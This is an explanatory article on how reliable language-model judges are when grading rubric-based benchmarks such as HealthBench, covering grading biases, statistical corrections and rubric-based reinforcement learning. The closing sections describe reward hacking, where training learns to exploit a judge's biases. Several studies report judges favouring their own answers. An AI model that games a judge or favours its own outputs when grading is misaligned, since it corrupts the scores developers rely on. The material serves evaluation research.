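A judge can agree with experts on nearly every verdict and still rank two models in the wrong order. This risk depends more on whether its mistakes favour one model than on how many it makes.

### Errors that cancel out and errors that don't

Suppose a test has 10,000 criteria, each worth one point. Experts find that model A meets 6,000 of them and model B meets 6,200. Two judges then grade the same answers.

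The careless judge makes 2,000 mistakes on each model. In half of them it accepts a criterion that the answer missed, and in the other half it rejects one that the answer met. The biased judge makes only 400 mistakes, but in all of them it accepts a criterion that model A missed.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | | 6,000 | 6,200 | B |
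| Careless judge | 80% | 6,000 | 6,200 | B |
| Biased judge | 98% | 6,400 | 6,200 | A |

The careless judge's mistakes are random error. In practice they would not cancel out exactly, but their net effect on the scores shrinks as the test gets longer. If the mistakes are independent, the careless judge would rank A first about 13% of the time with 1,000 criteria and almost never with 10,000. The biased judge's mistakes are systematic error, and they add four percentage points to A's score however long the test is.

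For rankings, the biases to worry about most are those that depend on which model wrote the answer or how it writes.

### Grading the same answer twice

Run-to-run variation is the easiest random error to measure, since the tester only has to send the judge the same request again. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. HealthBench's grader runs at a temperature of 0.5 by default, according to *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a study of the benchmark's mental health cases. The study lowered the temperature to 0 to get repeatable verdicts.

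Grades can vary between runs even at temperature 0. Farrow and colleagues regraded all their HealthBench answers on another day with GPT-4.1 at this setting. The results changed for some individual pairs of answers but were stable overall, as one would expect of random error.

Han and Kim measured how often two runs of the same judge disagreed on HealthBench criteria. The rate was 0% for Claude Haiku 4.5 at temperature 0, between 2% and 3.5% for three other judges, and 8.6% for GPT-6 Luna. Hisada and colleagues found a similar rate, 7.3%, when regrading Japanese answers. When GPT-6 Luna scored news summaries on a scale, two runs differed 24.6% of the time. A scale leaves more room for disagreement between runs, but the task was also different.

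Well-written criteria also seem to make verdicts more consistent. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged code changes against each criterion five times. Its verdict varied on 2% of 100 criteria written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 9% of those written by the weaker Qwen3-32B. *RubricsTree* (2026) found that scores for health answers varied less between runs with a structured rubric than with general principles, even at a low temperature.

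A model judge's verdict can be repeatable and still be wrong. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the answer does not ask the user for more information. In a check before their main experiment, Han and Kim gave Claude Haiku 4.5 an answer made up entirely of requests for more information. Haiku's explanation correctly described the answer as failing the criterion, but its verdict was "met". Running it again at temperature 0 would probably have produced the same mistake.

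### Order of presentation

When a judge compares two answers, it may favour one because of the order in which they appear. To test for this, researchers show it the same pair in both orders. An unbiased judge picks the same answer each time.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini usually preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could be due to chance. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare news summaries and counted the cases in which a judge's choice changed with their order. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second in 794 of 908 such cases, and GPT-4o-mini did so in 273 of 329. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such cases and a weaker preference for the second position.

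GPT-4o-mini tended to prefer the first answer in one study and the second in the other, so a tester can't look up a judge's preference and correct for it. The tester has to swap the order of the answers on the task at hand.

Yes-or-no criteria remove this bias because the judge sees only one answer. The order of the criteria can still matter if the judge reads the whole rubric at once. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that reordering or rewording a rubric shifted scores more when a method relied directly on the rubric's text. A good impression from one criterion may also carry over to the next, a bias known as the halo effect. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore has its judges check one criterion at a time in its main runs, as HealthBench does.

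### Length and confident wording

Longer answers are often more thorough, so a judge that rates them higher isn't necessarily biased. To isolate the effect of length, researchers make an answer longer without adding any facts and check whether the judge rates it higher.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) compared 50 answers with padded versions of them. Three judges preferred the padded versions, by 0.24 to 0.44 on a measure where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the originals, at −0.12. When the researchers tested shortened answers, these four judges recognised the more complete version at least 88% of the time. That is weak evidence that the three judges that preferred padding attended to content, since a judge that always picked the longer text would do equally well. Claude's results are better evidence because it did not prefer the longer text in the padding test.

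This method works only if the edit leaves the quality unchanged. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) checked this by asking six computer science graduate students to compare 250 pairs that differed in length and 250 that differed in tone.

Specific criteria seem to reduce length bias. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found no sign of it when each question had its own rubric. Padding an answer doesn't help it meet a specific criterion, such as specifying water at body temperature.

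Confident wording can also sway a judge. In *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, Datta and Baitalik (2026) compared equally correct answers, in several languages, that differed in how certain they sounded. In a pilot, judges seemed strongly biased against cautious answers, but most of that bias came from the templates used to write the answers. After the researchers repaired the templates, judges choosing between two equally correct answers still almost always picked the more assertive one.

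That is a poor tie-breaker in medicine, where the evidence is often uncertain. A judge that grades each answer separately never has to break a tie, and a physician can write a criterion that rewards admitting uncertainty. A criterion such as "communicates clearly" could still reintroduce the bias.

### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts too many bad answers. Testers can detect this by comparing its verdicts with those of experts and counting mistakes separately for answers the experts accepted and those they rejected.

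AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, from the National University of Singapore, describes judges that accept over 96% of valid outputs but recognise fewer than 25% of invalid ones. If 90% of a model's outputs are valid, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would pass 94% of them all and agree with experts about 89% of the time, which seems good. The same judge would pass 88% of the outputs of a model that got only 60% right. The 30-point gap between the models would shrink to six points, which random error or another bias could more easily reverse. A tester who knows both error rates can estimate a corrected pass rate.

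In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), simulated emergency patients pressed models to agree to requests they should have refused. Three judges voting together agreed almost perfectly with each of two physicians on whether the model had given in. But the judges counted 55.8% of the 95 conversations as appropriate refusals, while the physicians counted 49.5% and 44.2%. The difference seems to come largely from evasive answers. The physicians put 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations in a separate avoidance category, which the judges never used.

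*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that four judges were all more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on 50 answers. But the clinicians agreed on only 74% of these answers, and choosing the stricter one as the standard makes the judges look more lenient.

Other judges are too strict. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), judges tended to give AI agents that talk to patients lower scores than clinicians did. The judges in Hisada and colleagues' Japanese study used yes-or-no criteria and were also too strict on average. Yes-or-no criteria therefore don't determine how strict a judge will be, so a tester has to measure strictness for each judge and task.

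### Preference for a judge's own answers

GPT-5 might rate its own answers highly because they are good, because it is lenient with everyone, or because it favours its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, separated these explanations by using criteria that a program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then calculated a ratio:

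self-preference ratio = (error rate on the judge's own answers) ÷ (error rate on unrelated models' answers)

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were slightly higher, and only two were clearly beyond chance. On code, GPT-5's ratio was 20, but it was based on few mistakes, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict on 97% of the tests. A strong model's faulty code may also be harder to judge. When the researchers compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15.

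Yes-or-no criteria don't eliminate self-preference, even when they are completely objective. They reduce it compared with choosing between two answers, where a judge can directly favour its own, but Pombal and colleagues found about as much self-preference with criteria as with a single overall score.

The researchers also measured self-preference on HealthBench, where no program can supply the correct verdicts, so they used the majority vote of five models. After subtracting each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. But five of the 12 judges slightly underrated their own answers.

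It is hard to know how much of GPT-5's 4.6 points is bias without experts' verdicts. Many of the smaller judges scored GPT-5's answers well below the majority vote, and some of the five voting models may have undervalued them too. If so, GPT-5's scores for its own answers were partly justified. But including several model families in the vote could hide some of those families' self-preference.

Self-preference on HealthBench was stronger for negative criteria and for criteria about communication or emergency referrals. It was weaker for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to check.

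### The German clinical study

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, July 2026) reports far more physician verdicts per question than most studies. Its 3,800 questions came from flashcards that German medical students use to prepare for their state exam. Each question was a statement with one gap, which five models filled with a word or short term. For 80% of the questions, no model reproduced the reference answer exactly, so graders often had to decide whether different wording was correct.

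Ten physicians marked answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to judge. All ten graded the answers to the same 200 questions. Two physicians graded the answers to each remaining question, and the tenth physician added a vote if those two left any answer unsettled. Nine language models then graded all 19,000 answers using the same criteria.

On the 200 shared questions, a physician agreed with the majority of the other nine 88.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.709. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority 87.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.694. GPT-5.4 Mini came next at 84.5%, and Gemma 3 4B came last at 69.2%. Combining five judges did not clearly improve on Gemini alone.

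Like Calderon and colleagues' test, this comparison never measured physicians against their own verdicts, but it gave them a small advantage by leaving out answers on which they had abstained. The result doesn't prove that Gemini is as good as a physician, but any difference on these short answers is probably small.

The physicians and the judges differed much more in how often they abstained:

| Grader | Abstained on easiest questions | Abstained on hardest questions |
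|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.5% |

The two best judges never abstained, and the two that abstained most were the least accurate. Never abstaining isn't necessarily a fault in a language model, since it is trained on text about every specialty. Most of the physicians work in neurology departments and had good reason to abstain on other specialties. But Gemini disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight and flagged none for a person to check. The study did not test whether judges that abstained more often would do so on the answers they would otherwise misgrade. Under HealthBench's rules, a judge can't abstain, because every verdict must be "met" or "not met".

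Five of the judges had also answered the questions. Four rated their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more favourably than judges from other model families did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, rated its own answers 4.4 points less favourably. Judges also favoured related models in five of six comparisons, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was 6.2 points harsher on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

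The two models that answered the questions best were 9.4 points apart by the physicians' verdicts, so a preference of this size could reverse their order. However, unlike Pombal and colleagues, Philipp and colleagues did not subtract each judge's general leniency. A judge that graded every model leniently would also appear to favour itself, so the figures probably overstate self-preference for some judges. A more direct test would use the physicians' verdicts to compare each judge's mistakes on its own answers with its mistakes on other models' answers.

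The nine judges were mostly small or cheap models, run with little or no reasoning. The answers were also much shorter than medical advice, so the study is weak evidence of how well a judge would grade a full reply to a patient.

### The wording of a criterion

A verdict should depend on the answer as well as the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried to predict a judge's verdicts from the criterion alone. They had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, grade four other models' answers to HealthBench conversations, then trained a classifier on the criteria and verdicts without showing it the answers. The classifier's balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, where guessing would give 50%.

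This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers, because the classifier could have learned that small models are more likely to meet a criterion about seeing a doctor than one about an exact dose. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments.

In the first, another model wrote two answers for each criterion, one that met it and one that didn't. The judge got both verdicts right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs, gave both answers the same verdict in 44.4%, and reversed the verdicts in 17.8%. Tossing a coin for each answer would have got 25% of the pairs right.

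In the second experiment, the researchers kept the answer and reversed the criterion, so the verdict should have reversed too. It reversed for only 16.8% of answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those from the model Llama. The judge marked 82.4% of Gemma's answers "not met" under both versions of the criterion.

Some of those double rejections may have been correct. If "Advises water at body temperature" is reversed to "Advises against water at body temperature", an answer that never mentions temperature meets neither criterion. The researchers inspected the reversed criteria by hand, but the test is fair only if each one is an exact negation. The first experiment is more convincing, although the model that wrote the answers may not always have followed its instructions. Both experiments used one small judge, so the percentages are weak evidence about the larger models that usually grade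 HealthBench.

Tests of wording also need to allow for run-to-run variation. *JudgeSense* (2026) points out that a judge can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so a changed verdict after rewording may be noise. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) first measured this variation by grading twice with the original wording. The researchers then reversed the numbers on a scoring scale, so that a high number meant a bad answer, without changing the description of each level. In all 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, the reversed scores, once converted back, agreed with the original scores no better than the two original runs agreed with each other. The reversal affected every judge to some degree.

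Negation in yes-or-no criteria can cause a problem similar to that of reversed numbers, as it did when Claude Haiku 4.5 returned "met" for an answer it had just judged as failing. To test for this problem, *Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (2026) writes each requirement for Korean support conversations in an affirmative and a negated form with the same meaning, so a judge should give both the same verdict.

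Ordinary edits to a rubric can also change a judge's grades. Huynh, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* that adding examples and context increased judges' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics tended to reduce it. In *When Rubrics Backfire*, edits that seemed to preserve the criteria left benchmark results intact but reduced accuracy on the intended tasks by up to 27.9%. A team that rewords a rubric should therefore recheck the judge on the kind of answers it will grade. People can also exploit a judge's weaknesses deliberately, and a model trained on the judge's grades can learn to exploit them without anyone intending it.

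## Attempts to bring judges closer to expert opinion

Developers can try to improve a judge's verdicts by changing its instructions, its training or the rubric. They can also leave the verdicts unchanged and use a sample of expert labels to correct the final score. This correction is better justified, but it usually needs new expert labels for every model.

### Prompts, examples and separate requests

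The easiest way to bring a judge closer to expert opinion is to improve its prompt. A tester can show the judge examples of answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't, or send each criterion in its own request so that the judge is less likely to mix them up. Rao and Callison-Burch built both options into Autorubric.

According to Han and Kim, Huynh and colleagues found that separate requests tended to raise agreement with people, in addition to the gains from examples mentioned earlier. In ResearchRubrics (2025), Sharma and colleagues also found that concrete examples helped, but that having a language model expand the criteria hurt. The judge can learn something about what an expert meant from the expert's example, but a model that expands the criteria is partly guessing.

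HealthBench's official prompt already presents one criterion at a time and requires an explanation before the verdict, but it did worse than a verdict-only prompt in Han and Kim's tests. The majority vote of five judges had a macro F1 of 0.619 against physicians' verdicts with the official prompt and 0.681 when the same judges received the criterion and returned only a verdict. On the cases that both prompts covered, the gap was 0.062 (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088). This shows that an official prompt isn't necessarily the best one. It doesn't show that explanations do harm, because the comparison was exploratory and the prompts differed in other ways too.

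### Trained judges and panels

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, in this case on graded answers. *JudgeLM* (2023) used 100,000 judgments from GPT-4, which cost about $4,000. Having lawyers grade that many answers against rubrics would cost about $1.6 million, at the speed and hourly value in Yang and colleagues' study. However, a judge that learns to match GPT-4 also learns its mistakes. Expert labels would avoid that problem, but judges trained on them could still make other errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites several studies in which judges remained inaccurate after fine-tuning on human labels or after prompt optimisation.

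A panel of judges can vote instead. As with physicians, a majority vote removes many mistakes only if the judges don't all make the same ones.

Judges from one company may share more mistakes than judges from several. In Han and Kim's panel, three Claude models agreed with one another more than three small models from different companies did. The average kappa was 0.71 versus 0.58 on news summaries and 0.41 versus 0.38 on HealthBench. The groups also differed in model size, so the company may not be the reason.

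Taking a majority vote among language-model judges can't remove a bias they all share. In *CalibratedRubric*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) had language models grade legal work from Yang and colleagues' JudgmentBench. All the models were more lenient than the human graders, giving "met" verdicts 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for the humans.

### Rewriting the criteria that judges dispute

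A panel's disagreements may still reveal unclear criteria. If judges split over whether "use warm water" meets a criterion about body temperature, someone could rewrite the criterion. In October 2026, Han and Kim tested whether a language model could do this without human labels.

The panel consisted of Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. It graded news summaries, HealthBench answers and chatbot replies, which took 129,770 requests across six versions of the rubrics.

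Opus first split the rubrics for summaries and chatbot replies into separate clauses, but left HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria as they were. The judges then graded a fifth of the data, and the researchers counted how often each pair of judges disagreed on each clause. Opus was shown the answers that had caused disagreement, along with the judges' reasons, and rewrote each of the most disputed clauses once. For each quality being assessed, it rewrote at most five clauses and never more than half of the clauses. The judges then graded the other four fifths with the new rubrics.

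Almost any edit might help, for example by adding context, so the researchers made a control version in which Opus followed the same instructions but rewrote clauses chosen at random from the remaining ones. Opus edited 23 clauses in each version. The researchers set their hypotheses and tests before the main grading began.

The table shows how the rewritten rubrics changed agreement among the judges, measured with Krippendorff's alpha. This statistic resembles kappa but works for more than two graders and for rating scales.

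| Dataset | Among judges, compared with the original rubric | Among judges, compared with the control | With people, compared with the original rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | +0.074 | −0.007 |
| HealthBench | −0.012 | +0.003 | −0.023 |
| Chatbot replies | +0.027 | +0.007 | +0.005 |

Only the two gains in agreement among judges on news summaries met the researchers' standard for an effect. Choosing the disputed clauses to rewrite clearly mattered there, since rewriting other clauses barely increased agreement. But the judges came no closer to the experts. The confidence interval for that change runs from −0.037 to 0.021, so a small gain or loss remains possible.

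The drop of 0.023 on HealthBench was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test of the method, because Opus edited only five of the 34 criteria, and those five applied to 120 of the 799 cases.

The result on summaries is probably because Opus had no information about how the experts read a clause. It could settle the "warm water" dispute by accepting the phrase or by requiring a temperature. Either choice would make the judges agree with each other, but one would make them agree less with the physicians. Judges may also share standards that people don't use. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the control edits than after the edits to disputed clauses, although each difference could be due to chance.

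Han and Kim suggest finding unclear clauses by looking at where the judges disagree, then using a few human labels or the original instructions to decide what those clauses should mean. This approach seems right, and it would put expert time where it is most useful. Their results may not hold for every panel, because the editor and three of the five judges were Claude models.

### Dropping the criteria that judges dispute

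Chen and colleagues used the same signal but removed the disputed criteria. For each criterion, they counted the answers on which all the judges gave the same verdict and calculated a score:

measurability = (answers with a unanimous verdict + 1) ÷ (all answers graded + 2)

Under the strictest setting, a criterion needs a score of at least 0.80 to stay in the rubric. The score is (unanimous answers + 1) / (total answers + 2), where an answer is unanimous if all the judges give the same verdict on it. A criterion with nine unanimous answers out of ten scores 10/12, or 0.83, and stays, while one with eight out of ten scores 0.75 and is removed. The added 1 and 2 keep a criterion from scoring high on very few answers, so two unanimous answers out of two also score only 0.75.

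On the legal tasks, this raised the judges' agreement with human labels from a kappa of 0.604 to 0.743. The researchers chose the criteria without using human labels. Han and Kim did too, but their judges did not move closer to human judgments.

The main difference is that Han and Kim kept every criterion in the test, while CalibratedRubric made the test easier. Suppose a judge matches experts on 95% of 60 verdicts about clear criteria and 65% of 40 verdicts about unclear ones, for an overall agreement of 83%. If the tester drops the unclear criteria, agreement rises to 95%, even though the judge's verdicts are the same.

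That can be a reasonable trade-off for someone who only wants to rank models, but the rubric then measures less. The filter kept 367 of 819 criteria (45%) on two sets of financial tasks, and Chen and colleagues don't say how many legal criteria it kept. A physician may consider some of the lost criteria essential, and the one about water temperature could easily be among them. Peng and colleagues also removed unclear criteria from their benchmark, but they had people identify them and lost only about 6%.

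The judges' consensus on a legal criterion was also a poor predictor of whether they graded it as people did. The correlation between a criterion's measurability and the judges' agreement with people was only 0.127. On the financial tasks the correlation was above 0.55, but there the reference labels came from a language model. The filter made no difference on HealthBench, where the researchers had only two judges, fewer than the three the method needs.

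CalibratedRubric also adapts the scoring rule to the type of task, for instance by giving more weight to criteria about practical recommendations. Its ranking of financial research systems had the same correlation with a human ranking, 0.883, under the adapted rule as under plain yes-or-no scoring.

### Rubrics written by a model

Experts also spend time writing rubrics, and a model could take over that job too. In April 2026, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* compared expert-written and model-written rubrics on 823 patient encounters, 736 of them real. The health-records company Canvas Medical funded the study, which tested the company's own product, Hyperscribe, a tool that turns recordings of appointments into entries in a patient's record.

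For each encounter, two clinicians independently reviewed three to five notes from Hyperscribe, and each picked the best and worst notes and wrote a rubric. A language model then used the rubric to grade both notes three times. The rubric passed only if the best note's lowest score was above the worst note's highest. Just over half of the 5,797 rubrics passed, and the study used 1,646 of them, two per encounter.

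OpenAI's o3 wrote one rubric per encounter for about two cents, compared with $29.50 for a clinician's. Its rubrics didn't have to pass the test. The researchers then had a model use all three rubrics to grade ten notes per encounter from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe, and used Kendall's tau to compare the resulting rankings.

| Versions of Hyperscribe | Agreement between two clinicians' rubrics | Agreement between a clinician's rubric and o3's |
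|---|---|---|
| First four | 0.47 to 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.44 |
| Last three | 0.38 to 0.43 | 0.42 to 0.46 |

On the early notes, o3's rubrics were clearly worse substitutes for a clinician's rubrics than another clinician's were. On the later notes they were about as good, partly because the notes had improved. The median score rose from about 84% to about 95%, and at least a quarter of the later notes scored 100%. Because the later notes' scores differed so little, the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other.

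That doesn't explain why agreement with o3's rubrics held steady or rose slightly. The researchers attribute this to better rubrics from the model, but o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, so only the notes changed between versions. Every rubric had to include a criterion on completeness and another on repetition. A possible explanation is that these shared criteria affected the ranking more once the notes rarely missed points specific to a patient.

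Model-written rubrics therefore look useful for checking whether a new version of a good note-taking tool has become worse. The evidence doesn't extend far beyond that. A note can be checked against a transcript, but writing a rubric for medical advice requires knowing what the advice should be. The researchers also didn't measure how often o3's rubrics ranked a clinician's preferred note above the worst one, although they did this for the clinicians' rubrics.

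### Correcting the pass rate

A judge that makes mistakes can still produce an accurate total if the tester knows how often it makes them. Suppose a judge recognises 90% of the criteria that answers meet and 70% of those they don't meet. If a model truly meets 60% of the criteria, the judge accepts 90% of those and wrongly accepts 30% of the rest:

0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.66

A model that truly meets 80% appears to meet 78%. The judge overrates the weaker model and slightly underrates the stronger one, which shrinks the gap between them from 20 points to 12.

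Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recover the true rates with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true pass rate = (judge's pass rate + *u* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *u* − 1)

Here *m* is the share of met criteria that the judge marks as met, and *u* is the share of unmet criteria that it marks as unmet. For the first model, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.36/0.60 = 0.60. For the second, it gives 0.48/0.60 = 0.80.

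The tester has to estimate *m* and *u* from a sample that both experts and the judge have graded. The correction applies to the share of criteria met, not to the HealthBench score, which gives some criteria more points than others.

### When error rates differ between models

Estimating a judge's error rates once and using them for every model works only if the rates are the same for all the models, so that a verdict depends on whether the answer meets the criterion and not on which model wrote it. A judge that gives higher marks to its own answers or to confident wording breaks this condition.

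Suppose model A truly meets 60% of the criteria and model B meets 55%. The judge has the error rates above for model A, but model B writes so persuasively that the judge correctly marks only 50% of its unmet criteria as unmet. Model B's apparent pass rate is 0.55 × 0.90 + 0.45 × 0.50, or 72%. If the tester corrects both results with model A's error rates, model A gets 60% and model B gets 70%. The correction widens model B's lead from six points to ten, although model B is really five points behind.

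The correction made the comparison worse because it divides by *m* + *u* − 1, here 0.60, which magnifies any error in the rates. This quantity, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and the magnification grows as it approaches 0.

On MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers, Fiedler found that a judge's J can differ greatly between the models it grades. When Gemma 4 31B judged biology answers, its J was 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B. When Fiedler corrected biology scores using the same error rates across models, the comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.67 for Qwen and 0.64 for Gemma 3, a difference that could be due to chance. A tester therefore needs some expert labels for each model just to find out whether the models can share a correction.

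*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds a judge's error rates into the estimate, and one version allows the rates to vary between kinds of output. This could help if a judge is reliable on some answers and poor on others.

Another approach is to correct for a single known bias, such as a preference for long answers. This can backfire if length is also a sign of quality. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), longer news summaries tended to have higher human scores, and a correction for length made the judge worse at finding the best ones. The same kind of correction helped on a dataset where length was unrelated to quality. A tester needs human labels to know whether length and quality are related.

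### Prediction-powered inference

A different correction doesn't require the tester to estimate the judge's two error rates. In prediction-powered inference, the judge grades a large set of answers and experts grade a small random sample of the same model's answers. The tester then measures how far the judge was off on the sample and adjusts the overall result:

estimate = judge's mean on the large set + mean of (expert's score − judge's score) on the sample

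For example, suppose a judge gives a model a pass rate of 66% on 10,000 verdicts. Experts also gave verdicts in 200 cases, and on those the judge's pass rate is 67% and the experts' is 61%. The judge's rate is six points too high, so subtracting six points from 66% gives an estimate of 60%. The method also works for weighted scores, because it only needs the difference between the judge's score and the experts' score for each answer.

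The estimate is unbiased whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the experts grade a random sample of the answers. It can still be wrong by chance, and a judge whose grades track the experts' poorly may add more noise than information. A refined version gives such a judge less weight.

The table compares the methods using the variance formulas in Lee and colleagues and in Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. It assumes that the model being graded truly meets 60% of the criteria, with 200 randomly sampled expert labels and unlimited verdicts from the earlier judge.

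| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Expert labels alone, without a judge | ±6.8 points |
| Correction with estimated error rates | ±8.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.8 points |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best weight | ±5.3 points |

In this example, correcting with estimated error rates is less precise than using the experts' 200 verdicts alone. The formula uses those verdicts only to estimate the judge's error rates and leaves out how many of the 200 the experts marked "met". Lee and colleagues show that a more accurate judge can reverse this. If the judge correctly identified 95% of met criteria and 95% of unmet ones, the correction's margin of error would be about ±3.4 points, half that of the expert labels alone. With the judge in the example, the correction saves labels only when several models can share them, which again requires the judge's error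 rates to be the same for each model. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require equal error rates, but it needs a new sample for each model.

### How many labels a judge can save

Even the best version in the table makes 200 expert labels only about as informative as 325. Dorner and colleagues proved that no unbiased method using the same kind of data can do better than this:

greatest possible gain = 1 ÷ (1 − *r*²)

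Here *r* is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts'. In the example, *r* is about 0.62, which limits the gain to 1.63 no matter how many verdicts the judge gives.

High agreement doesn't guarantee a saving in expert labels either. The judge in the example agrees with the experts on 82% of verdicts. If a model met 90% of the criteria, a judge that marked 90% of them as met at random would also agree with the experts 82% of the time. But its verdicts would have zero correlation with theirs, so it would save no labels.

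Dorner and colleagues' main result covers new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge agrees with experts no more often than the model answers correctly, *r*² can't exceed one half. The judge can then at best halve the number of expert labels a test needs, for example from 1,000 to 500.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no scores, the greatest possible gain stayed below two, and often well below it, except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's stated probability for each answer instead of a yes or no raised the gains somewhat, but they remained below two when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

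Rubrics may save more expert time, because the limit of two assumes that judging is about as hard as answering. A model has to know that water for rinsing an ear should be at body temperature, while the judge only has to check whether the answer says so. For prediction-powered inference, Dorner and colleagues give a more general limit of twice the model's error rate divided by the judge's. If a judge is wrong on 15% of verdicts and a model misses 40% of the criteria, each expert label could be worth at most about five labels used without the judge. If a later model misses only 15%, the limit falls to two, so a judge that doesn't improve saves less expert time as the models it grades get better.

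## What happens when models are trained on rubric grades

Developers also use rubric grades to train models, where a judge's mistakes do more damage than in a benchmark. As well as giving one answer the wrong score, a mistake in training makes the model more likely to write similar answers, which the judge may misgrade in the same way.

### How rubric-based reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earned a high reward more likely. This works well on verifiable tasks, whose answers a procedure can check without relying on anyone's opinion. A computer can run a program and see whether it passes its tests, for example, but it can't do that with medical advice. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used a judge with a rubric instead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* treats their version as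 the standard one. Each training step has four parts:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question, usually 8 or 16.
2. A judge checks each answer against the question's rubric.
3. A program turns the verdicts into a reward, usually the weighted share of the criteria that the answer met.
4. The program compares each reward with the group's average, then adjusts the model so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely.

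For the last part, the studies below all use a method called GRPO, which divides each answer's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four answers to the ear-wax question score 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the best answer gets +1.4, the worst gets −1.4, and the other two get zero.

Only differences in grades within the group affect training. If all four answers leave out the warning about damaged eardrums, training won't push the model to include it. A judge that is equally lenient with all four does no harm, but mistakes that favour some answers over others do.

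Training of this kind raises scores. In October 2026, a Berkeley team described experiments with a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, in *Judging the Judges* (not the paper on padded answers, which has the same main title). After 100 steps of training on medical questions, the model's score on the English part of HealthBench rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on which of five judges supplied the reward. But on the 132 conversations labelled as emergencies, all seven trained models the team examined scored slightly lower than the untrained one. Each drop was small enough to be chance, though a real decline in emergencies would be a serious problem for a medical model.

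### Why training finds a judge's mistakes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a grade into three parts:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Bias is what the judge adds or subtracts for features that don't make the answer better or worse, and noise is random error.

Suppose the answers to one question vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, while bias and noise each have a standard deviation of 5 and all three are independent. Quality then accounts for 100/150 of the variance in scores, and bias and noise for 25/150 each. If an answer scores 12 points above its group's average, then on average 8 of those points come from quality, 2 from bias and 2 from noise. The model can't learn the noise, because it doesn't repeat, but it can learn to write in the way that earned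 the 2 points from bias.

As the model makes the easy improvements during training, its answers differ less in quality. If the standard deviation of quality falls to 5, the same 12-point lead consists of 4 points of quality, 4 of bias and 4 of luck, so training now rewards bias as much as quality.

This is why a judge that passed a meta-evaluation can fail in training. Researchers usually test the judge on ordinary answers, where the bias may be small, but training selects answers where the bias is large. After enough training steps, the model may write answers unlike any that the experts graded.

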